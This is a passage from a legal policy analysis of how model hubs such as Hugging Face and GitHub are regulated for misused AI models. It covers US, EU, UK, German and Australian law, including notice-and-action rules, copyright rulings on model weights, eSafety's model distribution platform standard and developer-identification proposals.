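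Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects the hub against most other claims, even after a complaint, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unidentified person had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained repeatedly to America Online. A federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company for removing the posts too slowly, because liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about.

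Section 230 does not protect a hub from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. It protects a hub only from liability for information that someone else provided, so the protection is clearer when the hub hosts a downloadable model than when it runs a demo. If a demo turns a photograph of someone into a fake nude, the uploader supplied the model and the visitor supplied the photograph, but the hub's computers made the image. The victim could argue that the hub helped create it.

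Two recent laws narrow hosts' protection for sexual images. Under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content must remove an intimate image of an identifiable person, published without that person's consent, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty has applied since May 2026 and covers AI-made images. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and victims cannot sue under this part of the Act. The law has no counter-notice process, and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect platforms to remove lawful pictures rather than risk missing the deadline.

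California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps to make or spread sexual deepfakes. A company whose service keeps a deepfake pornography site running is presumed to be breaking the law if it does not stop serving the site within 30 days of receiving evidence about it. Statutory damages run up to $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A defendant would probably argue that Section 230 prevents the law from being enforced against hosts.

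| Rule | What a complaint can be about | Time limit | If the uploader never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Any illegal content, including offers of illegal products and services | "Expeditiously" | Removal stands |
| US copyright procedure | Infringing copies | "Expeditiously" | Removal stands |
| Section 230 | No duty to respond | None | The hub may keep or remove the material |
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images of an identifiable person | 48 hours | Removal stands |
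| AB 621 | Services supplied to deepfake pornography sites | 30 days | The supplier must stop all the same |

### A model as content and as a tool

Legislators wrote most of these rules with posts, pictures, songs and listings in mind. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether the law forbids it, but nobody can judge a file of weights by looking at it. Most of the content people object to does not exist until someone runs the model.

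Gorwa and Veale identify two difficulties. The first is that models contain content, because they can memorise parts of their training data. Earlier research found that GPT-J, the model underneath GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt can reproduce a text, they see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed file, which the law treats like the original. Otherwise, anyone could distribute abuse images or pirated books by putting them inside a model. A hub that ignored a notice about such a model could then be liable under the ordinary rules.

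Deciding what a model contains is much harder when the model reproduces a style, a voice or the facts of someone's life without copying any particular source. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. The answer varies between branches of law. British law on child abuse images already covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image that looks like a photograph, which could include some image models. Copyright law has no such clause and does not protect facts, though data protection law may apply to them.

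A model is also a tool, and Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a hub could judge it: by its maker's intended use, by misuse the hub has learned of, or by its likely uses. The maker's intention is the easiest to check, since the model's name and description often reveal it. Judging likely uses requires far more expertise and amounts to something like strict liability (liability without fault).

Notice and action corresponds most closely to judging a model by known misuse. But a notice may show that someone has used a model to commit a crime, and the model may still be lawful, as a kitchen knife is after a stabbing. The DSA's definition of illegal content helps a little because it includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity", such as the sale of a banned product. A page that offers an undressing service can therefore be illegal content even if the file behind it contains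 no illegal picture.

American copyright law forbids people to offer technology for getting round copy protection. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America used this rule to demand that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub removed the program, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that it did not break any protection. The company also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. Gorwa and Veale counted more than forty cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub offered to put developers in touch with legal help. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, could afford the lawyers, but a small hub would probably have left the program offline.

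### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no rules for a model like GPT-4chan when the case arose in June 2022. Kilcher had trained the model on posts from a 4chan board, then run a chatbot built on it that posted more than 30,000 times on the same board. He then uploaded the model to Hugging Face and published a video in which he called it the worst AI ever.

Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tried the browser demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racist slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds and Jews. Well-known researchers called the experiment unethical and said that the model had probably caused harm or would do so. One anonymous user objected to the model's removal, arguing that "a model is a tool", and it did have respectable uses, such as research on software that detects hate speech.

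When Delangue's staff dropped his proposed compromise and blocked GPT-4chan, no court or authority had ordered them to. Offensive speech is mostly lawful in the United States. Some of the model's output might be criminal in Germany, but it appeared only when a user asked for it. Under a strict notice-and-action rule, Hugging Face could probably have left the model available.

The company wrote its rules afterwards. Its 2021 terms said little more than that it could remove content that concerned it. An August 2022 policy set rules for comments and discussions but only invited feedback on how to treat models and datasets. The June 2023 policy applied one list of prohibitions to all content, including bans on harassment and on sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Under the DSA, the company would now have to tell Kilcher which rule he had broken.

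A hub that can remove lawful models can also remove them for bad reasons. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently produced recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited a clause in the underlying voice software's licence that prohibited religious and political uses. The company published the takedown request with the sender's identity blacked out, and later attributed it to the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. GitHub had received a similar request from the Chinese authorities in 2021, and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

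### Whether weights can be illegal copies

If weights can contain a copyrighted work, a model file may be illegal in itself, and a hub would have to treat a notice about it like a notice about a pirated film. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether weights can contain such a work, within a week of each other in November 2025.

The London case was Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, said that Stability had trained the image model Stable Diffusion on its photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training and argued instead that Stability was importing an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering the finished model there. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article" under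 the Copyright Act. But the court held that an infringing copy must contain a copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

In Munich, the music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over German song lyrics. ChatGPT returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that they were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's parameters (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court did not think it mattered exactly how memorisation works. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it covered the preparation of training material but not copies that stayed in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the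 lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The German and British rulings contradict each other less directly than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests, because the facts differed. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty argued only that making Stable Diffusion had involved copying, not that the model contained its pictures. GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced the lyrics. A British court that saw a model reproduce a whole song might well find that the model contained a copy.

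Neither ruling is final. In December 2025 the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal, because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a new point of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The same Munich regional court has meanwhile gone further. On 31 July 2026 it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, over six musical works. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). That judgment is not final either, according to GEMA's lawyers, Raue (2026).

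The Suno ruling matters more to hubs than the OpenAI ruling, because the court found that merely offering the model, as hubs do, infringed the right to communicate the songs to the public. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the court held Suno responsible because it had trained the model and controlled its design, and a hub has usually done neither. In a 2021 case about YouTube and the file host Cyando, the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform does not itself communicate users' uploads to the public unless it does more than provide the platform, for instance by failing to act quickly once it knows of a specific illegal file.

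A notice about memorised songs would be hard for a hub to act on. Some of the prompts in the Suno case had to be entered more than 100 times, and the judgment runs to 143 pages, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. A hub's moderator could hardly recognise the infringement without a detailed legal examination, which the DSA does not require. The notice would also need the address of every repackaged version and fine-tune that had inherited the song. Once a court has ruled on a particular model, the hub's position is much simpler, and it could block that model for German users only.

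In Britain, the result could depend on how users reach the model. The High Court treated downloads of the weights as importation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Someone who uses a model on a server abroad imports nothing, so Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that Stability could escape liability by offering the model only over the web, even if Getty wins its appeal. This would be a strange outcome for a hub, because its downloads would be riskier than its demos even though the demos are the part it controls.

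### The DeepSeek app in Germany

The Berlin data protection authority tried notice and action against an unreachable developer in 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot app sent German users' data to China, and the authority found that the company lacked the safeguards EU law requires for such transfers. The company still had no branch in the EU, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*. On 6 May the authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app from German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal requirements, but it did none of these.

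On 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) therefore sent notices under Article 16 to Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores. The Spokesman-Review reported that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it. A fine would have been hard to collect in China, whereas Apple and Google both have European companies that had to review the notices.

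Apple and Google did not have to agree with the notice. By August the app was still available, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, a less established source than the others. Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not responded. An Article 16 notice from an authority carries no more legal force than one from a private citizen, and judging whether data transfers to China are lawful takes a detailed legal examination.

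Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions the whole approach because it would make Apple and Google judge complicated data protection disputes, and an app could be illegal in one EU country and lawful in the next on the basis of a non-binding notice. The objection is reasonable, but it supports letting authorities order removal at least as much as it supports leaving the app alone. Under Article 9, a store that received a valid order would not have been as free to disagree.

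The notices were about where the app sent people's data. They did not concern DeepSeek's open weights, which stayed on Hugging Face throughout. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so the authority had no reason to ask for the weights to be removed on this ground.

### The two cases

The woman in Case A does not need to find the uploader, because in the EU she, a charity or anyone else can notify the hub. Her best complaint is about the demo, because the EU's nudification ban covers AI systems made for that purpose, and a moderator can see from the page what the demo does. The downloadable LoRA is a harder case, since it is one component of a system and contains no picture of her. Even under the Munich court's reasoning, it would not be a copy of her photograph. But a file whose name and description advertise undressing is easy to connect to a banned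 use, and it breaks Hugging Face's rules in any event.

The hub can act even if the uploader never answers. It removes the demo and the file, keeps both offline unless someone contests the decision, and sends its reasons to the account's e-mail address. If the same person returns under another made-up name, the hub must receive a new notice or find the file through its own voluntary checks. A court can order a host to remove identical material in future, but such an order is easier to enforce against an exact copy than against a LoRA that someone has retrained for an hour.

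She has fewer legal options in America. The picture is in her classmates' chat, not on the hub, so the 48-hour rule does not require the hub to act unless the model's page displays a picture of her. Copyright does not help much either, because the LoRA does not contain her photograph and she may not own the rights to that photograph. If she lives in California, she could send the hub evidence about the demo and sue after 30 days, but the hub would probably invoke Section 230.

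She is unlikely to get compensation under any of these rules. A hub that acts promptly keeps its protection, and a hub that ignores her is liable, at most, for what follows the notice. Her classmates made their picture before she knew the tool existed, so she has to seek money from someone else. Her notice may protect later victims, who could have a claim if the hub did nothing. To notify the hub, she first has to find out which of many similar tools her classmates used, unless someone else reports it.

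A notice has a much weaker legal basis in Case B. Bad advice about a medicine does not make a general language model illegal, and the hub has no duty to remove a lawful model because its developer ignores letters. If the developer failed to appoint a required authorised representative, the regulator could take an approach like the Berlin authority's and argue that the model is on the EU market unlawfully and that the listing is therefore illegal content. That argument is untested for models, and it fails if the open-source exemption applies, as it often would.

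The app is a better target. If the firm sells it as a source of medical advice without the approval a medical device needs, the regulator can notify the app stores of a specific breach by a named seller, or order the app's removal if national law allows. Notice and action works here because the firm is known and the illegality is clear, but the regulator could then have gone to the firm directly.

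The rules fit the aggregator worst, because Articles 6 and 16 concern information that a host stores for its users, and an aggregator may store no model. It also chooses which models to list, sets the terms on which customers reach them and takes a share of the price. A lawyer for the injured man would say this makes it a seller. A lawyer for the aggregator would reply that it only passes messages between a customer and a hosting company, and EU law protects services that merely transmit information even more strongly than it protects hosts.

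## The view that platforms should have safety duties of their own

Some people think a platform should take precautions before anyone complains about a model, because it chooses which models to offer and on what conditions. They would give it duties that apply whatever the developer does, and have a regulator enforce them. This is stricter than a rule that only requires a host to respond to notices, which lets it do nothing about a file until somebody complains.

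Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, argues for such duties. In November 2025 it called hubs such as Hugging Face "gatekeepers" of powerful AI models, much like app stores. Apple and Google check apps before listing them, and most people would think badly of a store that waited for victims to report an app that stole passwords. People looking for a model usually start at a hub, and a hub can refuse to list a model.

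The analogy matters most when the developer is unreachable. A regulator can write rules for anonymous uploaders, but an uploader who ignores them loses nothing. A hub has staff, money and a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. Chau and He (2025) argue more generally that those who control AI infrastructure should take reasonable steps once they learn of harm. On that principle, a hub might have to delete a reported file and also look for copies, warn businesses that use the model or stop the same person from uploading it again.

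Supporters also think that notice and action places too much of the burden on victims, who have to find the right tool before they can report it. eSafety's *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) contrasts the Australian regulator's removal powers, which apply to particular material after someone has shared it, with its codes and standards, which require services to reduce the risk beforehand.

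These duties concern how a platform runs its service. A regulator can fine a hub that has no working reporting tool, even if nobody has been hurt as a result. In return, a hub that takes proper precautions does not have to compensate people hurt by a harmful model that they failed to catch.

### How the Australian standard works

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their members, and eSafety can write a binding standard if a draft falls short. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), the commissioner refused in May 2023 to register the industry's code for "designated internet services" because it lacked appropriate safeguards for the community. eSafety then wrote its own standard, consulted on it and registered the final version in June 2024. It took effect on 22 December 2024, and eSafety promised not to enforce it for the first six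 months except in exceptional cases.

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies to designated internet services wherever their operators are, to the extent that people in Australia use them. A designated internet service is, roughly, any website or app other than a social network, a messaging service or an on-demand programme service. A hub in New York or Hangzhou therefore has the same duties as one in Sydney, and it does not have to appoint an Australian representative.

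The standard covers the worst material in Australia's classification scheme, which nobody may legally sell or import. Class 1A consists of child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and depictions of extreme crime and violence. Class 1B is less severe and includes detailed instructions for illegal drug use. AI-generated material counts the same as photographs and films.

Model hubs have their own category, the "model distribution platform". It covers any service that "has a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and lets users upload models. The service includes the models on the site and the descriptions and other files that go with them. It does not include pictures that someone makes at home with a downloaded model, but users must still be able to report those pictures to the hub.

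| Section | What a hub must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Publish terms that ban illegal material and require uploaders to take appropriate steps against misuse of their models; enforce them | Terms: always. Enforcement: once the hub knows of a breach |
| 14(2) | Have systems that end breaches involving class 1A material and make new ones less likely | Systems: always. Action: once the hub knows |
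| 15 | Remove child exploitation and pro-terror material; take appropriate action on a model that people have used to make it; close repeat offenders' accounts | Once the hub knows |
| 18 | Tell the police about serious and immediate threats to someone in Australia; pass new material to specialist organisations | Once the hub finds the material |
| 22(2) | Run systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to make or share child exploitation or pro-terror material | Always |
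| 27 and 28 | Offer an easy reporting tool; acknowledge and investigate reports; tell the person the outcome | Tool: always. The rest: after a report |

Much of this resembles notice and action, since the hub has to act on a particular model only once it knows about the misuse. Section 13 goes further by making the hub place requirements on uploaders in advance. If eSafety takes a hub to court for failing to enforce those requirements, the hub must produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate. Under Section 15, the hub must also ensure that people whose accounts it has closed for breaking these rules do not open new ones, which is hard on a site where a new account takes little more than a new e-mail address.

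Section 22(2) imposes the most demanding duty, because it applies even if a hub has received no complaint and does not know of any particular file. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives examples for services in general, such as blocking search terms associated with child exploitation, showing warnings and using signals that identify banned users who return. A hub must have some such system, but it needs automated tools only where these are "appropriate". That depends partly on the risk and on the size and reach of the service, so a small hub for weather models would have little to do.

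Unlike many other websites, hubs do not have to assess the risks of their service unless they change it materially. They also do not have to scan for known abuse images, although file-storage services do. eSafety gave hubs a fixed list of duties instead, which saves paperwork and makes the duties predictable. But a hub can comply without working out which of its models are most dangerous. A second code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which deals with pornography and other age-restricted material, also exempts hubs from risk assessment.

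The maximum penalty for an individual is 30,000 penalty units for each contravention, and a company can face five times as much. At A$330 a unit, the maximum for a company is A$49.5 million (30,000 × 330 × 5). Only a court can impose this penalty. eSafety can first issue a formal warning, accept a binding promise from the company or send an infringement notice. As a last resort, it can ask the Federal Court to order a service to stop operating in Australia, which matters for a hub that Australian fines can't reach. It can do this only after repeated breaches and if the service poses a significant risk to the community.

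### Hosted demos and Note 3

The standard has much stricter rules for generative AI services that can make sexually explicit or illegal material, unless their safeguards reduce the risk to almost nothing. The company behind such a service must have enough qualified staff, prevent the service from producing child exploitation or pro-terror material, test its models regularly, and automatically detect child abuse material in training data, users' requests and outputs.

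Note 3 to the definition of a model distribution platform excludes a hub that lets visitors run uploaded models from this class, even if visitors can use a hosted model to make such material. This is consistent with how the standard sorts services. A service that fits several categories generally goes into the one closest to its main purpose, and a hub mainly distributes models.

The result is hard to justify for demos. If the uploader in Case A ran the undressing tool on a separate website, the stricter rules would apply to that site. When the tool runs as a demo on a hub, the hub's computers generate the pictures, but the company has only a hub's duties. The uploader may still owe the stricter duties as the person offering the demo, but nobody knows who the uploader is. eSafety's gatekeeper argument should apply most strongly here, because every request and finished picture passes through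 the hub's own machines.

eSafety could narrow the gap by interpreting Section 22(2) generously. Checking requests is a reasonable way to "disrupt" misuse of a demo, whereas a hub has no means of doing this for a downloaded model. But a hub's lawyer would reply that the standard lists those checks among the duties of the stricter class, and that eSafety deliberately left hubs out of it.

### The industry's objections

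Communications Alliance (2024), the main trade body of Australia's communications industry, told eSafety that hubs would find the draft duties "largely impossible to comply with". A hub can choose which models to list, but after a download it has no contact with the person using the model and cannot see what they make, so the Alliance thought a hub could not respond to users' reports or scan prompts and outputs. It wanted the law to focus on whoever controls the service and deals with its users, and to treat hubs as leniently as companies that supply software to businesses.

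The trade body was right that a hub cannot supervise downloaded models, but a hub can act on a report about a picture without seeing it being made. Someone can send the hub the model's name, and staff can read its description, look at the sample pictures on its page and decide whether to keep it. eSafety had already made this point in a passage that the Alliance quoted, which said that hubs cannot reach into the models but "can and do moderate what models they distribute".

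The Alliance also warned that eSafety was moving too early, while the Australian government was still preparing its wider AI policy and other countries were settling on their own definitions. Following different rules in dozens of countries is a real burden for a hub, but the burden is small for duties concerning child abuse material, which hubs already forbid almost everywhere.

eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) shows how far the regulator gave way. It limited the category to services that host models uploaded by users. It dropped the duties on hubs to maintain particular staffing and supervision, invest in new safety technology and assess possible safety features, accepting that some of the obligations were disproportionate or infeasible. It kept the reporting tool, which the Alliance had also called unworkable.

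eSafety also changed what hubs must report when it asks for a compliance report, which it can do once a year. Under the draft, a hub would have had to count the models that people could foreseeably use to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Companies said that they could not identify such models, and the final standard asks only how many models the hub found to be in breach of its terms. A hub that never looks can truthfully answer "none". But it must also explain how it identified the models it counted, so eSafety can at least ask what lay behind a low figure.

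The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, objected in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Industry Standards in Australia* that the drafts did not distinguish enough between kinds and sizes of company. The final text partly addresses this by tying "appropriate" measures to a service's risk and reach. A small hub still has to work out what "appropriate" requires, and may not be able to pay for legal advice.

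eSafety argues in its explanatory statement that the standard does not restrict lawful speech, because Australian law already prohibits making and sharing the material it covers. This is convincing for an abuse image but less so for a model, which may have one criminal user and thousands of lawful ones. But section 15(4) requires the hub to take "appropriate action" on the model, so it could turn off a demo, add a safety filter or restrict access to adults with verified accounts before deleting the file.

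### GitHub and Hugging Face

In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub, in letters it has since released with the names blacked out, that it considered the site a model distribution platform. It was concerned that GitHub's terms did not appear to require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models would generate child exploitation material. It was also concerned that GitHub seemed to offer Stable Diffusion 1.5, or something substantially the same, although researchers had found that people used the model to make child abuse images and that its training data contained such images. Runway, the model's developer, had withdrawn its copy from Hugging Face the year before, so eSafety was asking a platform to deal with a model that its developer had abandoned.

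GitHub denied that it was such a platform. It pointed out that it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB, while models are often many times that size. Its separate service for large files was limited to 2 to 5 GiB and had few users. GitHub said it mostly held code and documents, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

eSafety replied on 5 June that supplying models only has to be *a* purpose of the service, not its main one. GitHub Models, a feature that gives developers access to selected AI models, was enough to show this, even though users cannot download the models there. And it did not matter that GitHub was poorly suited to storing models, because users were able to upload them, in several pieces if necessary. eSafety added that code and scripts for training or running a model counted too.

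GitHub replied that users could not upload anything to the curated list and that GitHub did not host the models on it. It said that because it did not run uploaded models, it could not detect their misuse or enforce many of the required policies. It also argued that it fitted the definition of a social media service, because developers follow each other and post code. If so, the standard would not apply, since social media services have a separate code. GitHub asked for further discussion, and the published letters end without an agreement.

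eSafety has the better case on the wording. The definition requires only that a service has a certain purpose and allows a certain kind of upload, and does not say that both must belong to the same feature. GitHub's file limit keeps out large models but not small add-on files. A LoRA that alters 200 grids of the size described earlier, with two bytes per number, takes up about 50 MiB, so the LoRA in Case A could fit on GitHub as an ordinary file.

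GitHub's practical worry deserves more sympathy. If any site that holds model code is a model hub, the category could include many general software archives whose operators know little about AI. eSafety would answer that the duties are light and that "appropriate" requires less of such a site. That answer is less reassuring for a university department that runs its own archive than it is for GitHub.

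In November 2025 eSafety reported that Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to create child exploitation material, some of it showing real children and survivors of abuse. After eSafety raised its concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require every account holder to take steps to keep their models from being misused for child exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach of these terms and does nothing, eSafety can seek the A$49.5 million penalty (eSafety, 2025).

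The same announcement described a British company that ran three of the world's most popular "nudify" services. Australians made about 100,000 visits a month to them, and the company advertised the option to undress "any girl". After eSafety issued a formal warning in September, the company blocked Australian users. This was a good result, but the company was reachable and ran the services itself, so the case is weak evidence of how a hub would deal with an uploader who had vanished.

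Hugging Face's new clause does less than it appears to when the uploader is anonymous. A sentence in the terms will not deter people who upload undressing tools under made-up names, and Hugging Face cannot sue them for breaking it. The clause is useful because it gives the company a clear ground for removal. In July 2026, the AI Forensics audit found undressing models still on the site, although it mainly tested tools on pictures of adults, whom the clause does not protect.

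### Other ways to write the duty

The European Union, Britain and California have each chosen a narrower rule than Australia's, aimed at a type of tool or at a missing label.

The AI Act's ban on nudification has applied in the EU since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market for making such material, or without reasonable safeguards against it, and a business may not use a system to make it. As with the Act's other prohibited practices, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The safeguards rule can apply to a general image editor that undresses people on request, not just to a tool advertised for that purpose.

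Whether a hub breaks the ban by running someone else's demo depends on the hub's role. If the demo counts as an AI system, its provider is normally the uploader, who made it and offers it under their own account name. The hub could become the provider if it presented the demo as its own product. Otherwise a regulator would have to show that the hub is a deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of their work.

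A regulator could point out that the hub supplies the computers, can stop the demo and may earn money from faster hardware. The hub would answer that the uploader chose to offer the tool and the visitor chose how to use it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices seem to support the hub's position, because they tie authority to responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how people use it. The AI Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts in place.

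Most likely, then, the hub does not break the ban simply by running an uploaded demo, but it risks losing its protection as a host if it keeps the demo online after a clear notice. Its position would be weaker if it had chosen the model, promoted the demo or sold access to the model through its own API. No court has ruled on this yet because the ban is only days old.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence can apply to a LoRA made or adapted for this purpose, even though the file contains no picture and does nothing without its base model. It therefore doesn't depend on whether weights "contain" an image.

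Hubs possess and supply files, so the wording of the offence fits what they do. But British laws on abuse images normally excuse hosts that do not know what they are storing, and a general model that somebody misuses is not a tool "made or adapted" for abuse. For a hub, such an offence works much like notice and action, except that the penalty is prison rather than damages. Staff have a strong reason to remove a reported file at once but little reason to look for others.

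California's AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, includes a rule for websites and apps that offer the code or weights of generative AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a system that fails to put the disclosures required by state law into the content it makes. These disclosures are hidden labels in images, video and audio that identify, among other things, the system that made them. The rule is part of California's AI Transparency Act, and its main purpose is to help people recognise AI-made content.

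This duty is easier for a hub to carry out than judging harm, because its staff can run the model and check whether the label is there. It also applies when the developer is unreachable. But a person who runs open weights at home can often switch the labelling off, and a label does not make a fake nude any less humiliating. A label may help an investigator identify the model that made the picture, which the woman in Case A needs to know.

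| Rule | Harm it addresses | What it requires of a hub | Must the hub know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Mainly child exploitation and pro-terror material | Terms, reporting tools, and systems to deter and disrupt misuse | Only for action on a particular model or user |
| EU nudification ban | Sexual images without consent; child abuse material | Not to supply or use a banned system, if the hub is its provider or deployer | As a host, yes |
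| UK tool offence | Child abuse images | Not to possess or supply a tool made or adapted for them | As a host, normally yes |
| California's AB 853 | Unlabelled AI-made images, video and audio | Not to offer systems that leave out the required labels | Yes |

Of the four rules, only Australia's gives hubs a continuing duty to make misuse harder. The other three matter to a hub mostly after it has learned something about a particular model, so they leave victims with more of the work of finding the model.

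### The two cases

If the woman in Case A is an adult and looks like one, the main Australian duties do not help her. They concern child exploitation and pro-terror material, and the second code is meant to keep children away from pornography, not to protect the people pictured in it. eSafety has separate powers over intimate images shared without consent, but these are aimed at the images, not the model.

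The answer changes if she is 17, or if the picture makes her look like a child. She could report the picture and the model to the hub, even though her classmates made the picture elsewhere. The hub would have to investigate and tell her the outcome. Once it knew that people had used the LoRA to make child exploitation material, it would have to take appropriate action, which would almost certainly mean deleting a tool with no other purpose. It would also have to stop the uploader from coming back, even though it doesn't know who the uploader is.

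The EU ban is the most useful of these rules for an adult woman, because it supports a notice about the demo. Britain's offence concerning child abuse images would not cover a tool aimed at adults, but in December 2025 the government promised a separate offence for such tools.

She would receive no money under any of the rules. Penalties go to the state, and a hub that followed the Australian standard would owe her nothing even if her classmates had found the LoRA there the day before. Supporters can reply that screening uploads and blocking obvious search terms might have prevented the picture, which would have helped her more than damages. Whether this would have worked depends on how well hubs can recognise such models, since an uploader can give the file an innocent name.

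Almost all of Case B falls outside these duties, because wrong advice about a medicine is not child exploitation, terrorism, a sexual image or an unlabelled video, and the model that gave it was not made to do harm. The hubs can keep offering the weights. The Australian standard would probably treat the app as a low-risk service, since it gives health information.

The aggregator has even fewer duties than the hubs under the Australian standard. It does not let users upload models, so it is not a model distribution platform. If its customers are businesses that build the models into their own products, eSafety would probably put it in the "enterprise" category, which it treats as low-risk. The aggregator would then have to keep records, give eSafety certain documents on request, and report changes that made its service much more likely to produce explicit or illegal material.

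Supporters of platform duties could extend them to cases like this by adopting the broader principle that Chau and He propose. Suppose the health regulator tells the aggregator that the model recommends dangerous doses. The aggregator cannot correct the weights, but it knows which customers send requests to the model and could warn all of them the same day. A hub could put the warning at the top of the model's page. Neither would have to decide whether the model is illegal, or take it away from people who use it to translate letters.

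The difficulty is deciding which reports should trigger such a duty. Every language model gives wrong answers, and a platform that had to pass on each complaint would send its customers so many warnings that they would soon stop reading them. A duty limited to findings by a public authority would avoid this, and would give the regulator in Case B somewhere to send its evidence when the developer does not reply. The regulator would still have to do the testing without the developer's records.

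## The view that developers must be identified and represented before a model is listed

In Case B, the regulator has to test the model without help because the developer does not answer its letters. To avoid this, some people would require developers to prove who they are before a platform lists their models, and would require foreign developers to appoint a local representative whom victims and authorities can contact. The first requirement is called a know-your-developer rule, after the know-your-customer rules that make banks check who their customers are.

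The argument for this requirement is that a known developer has something to lose. Researchers can warn it about faults, victims can sue it, and the police can question it. A developer that expects this has a reason to test its model properly, or not to upload an undressing tool at all, whereas an anonymous uploader can ignore all of this.

A hub is a good place to collect a developer's name, because everyone who uploads there must first open an account. Its staff would check each person once and would not have to inspect every new model or decide whether any model is dangerous. Identity checks would also make bans harder to evade, because a banned uploader can get a new e-mail address in minutes but few people have a second passport. Google gives a similar reason for checking the makers of Android apps. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) wrote that the company wanted to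 stop malicious actors from "hiding behind anonymity".

The hub has to collect the developer's name before listing a model, because a court may not be able to obtain it later. Under Article 10 of the DSA, an order for information about a user covers only what the platform has already collected to provide its service. For a typical hub account, that may be an e-mail address and an unverified name.

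### Rules for sellers and app developers

Online marketplaces already have to identify many of their sellers. Article 30 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, applies to platforms on which consumers can conclude contracts with traders at a distance. Before a trader can offer anything to people in the EU, the platform must obtain:

- its name, address, telephone number and e-mail address;
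- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification;
- its payment account details;
- its registration number, if it is in a trade register;
- a declaration that it will offer only products and services that comply with EU law.

The platform must make "best efforts" to check these details against free official databases or reliable documents. The trader remains liable for the accuracy of the details. Buyers can see the trader's contact details, registration and declaration, but the platform keeps the identity document and payment details private. The platform must suspend a trader who fails to correct wrong information, and delete the records six months after the relationship ends.

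A hub that offers free downloads falls outside Article 30 because its visitors don't buy anything from the uploaders. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that even a social network where traders sometimes make deals in the comments is not a marketplace, unless the network actively helps, for instance with a checkout. Accepting a model's licence is arguably a contract with the developer, but hobbyists are usually not traders, and people who download models for their work are not consumers. Article 30 is more likely to cover a hub where creators sell early access to their models, although Article 29 exempts small firms.

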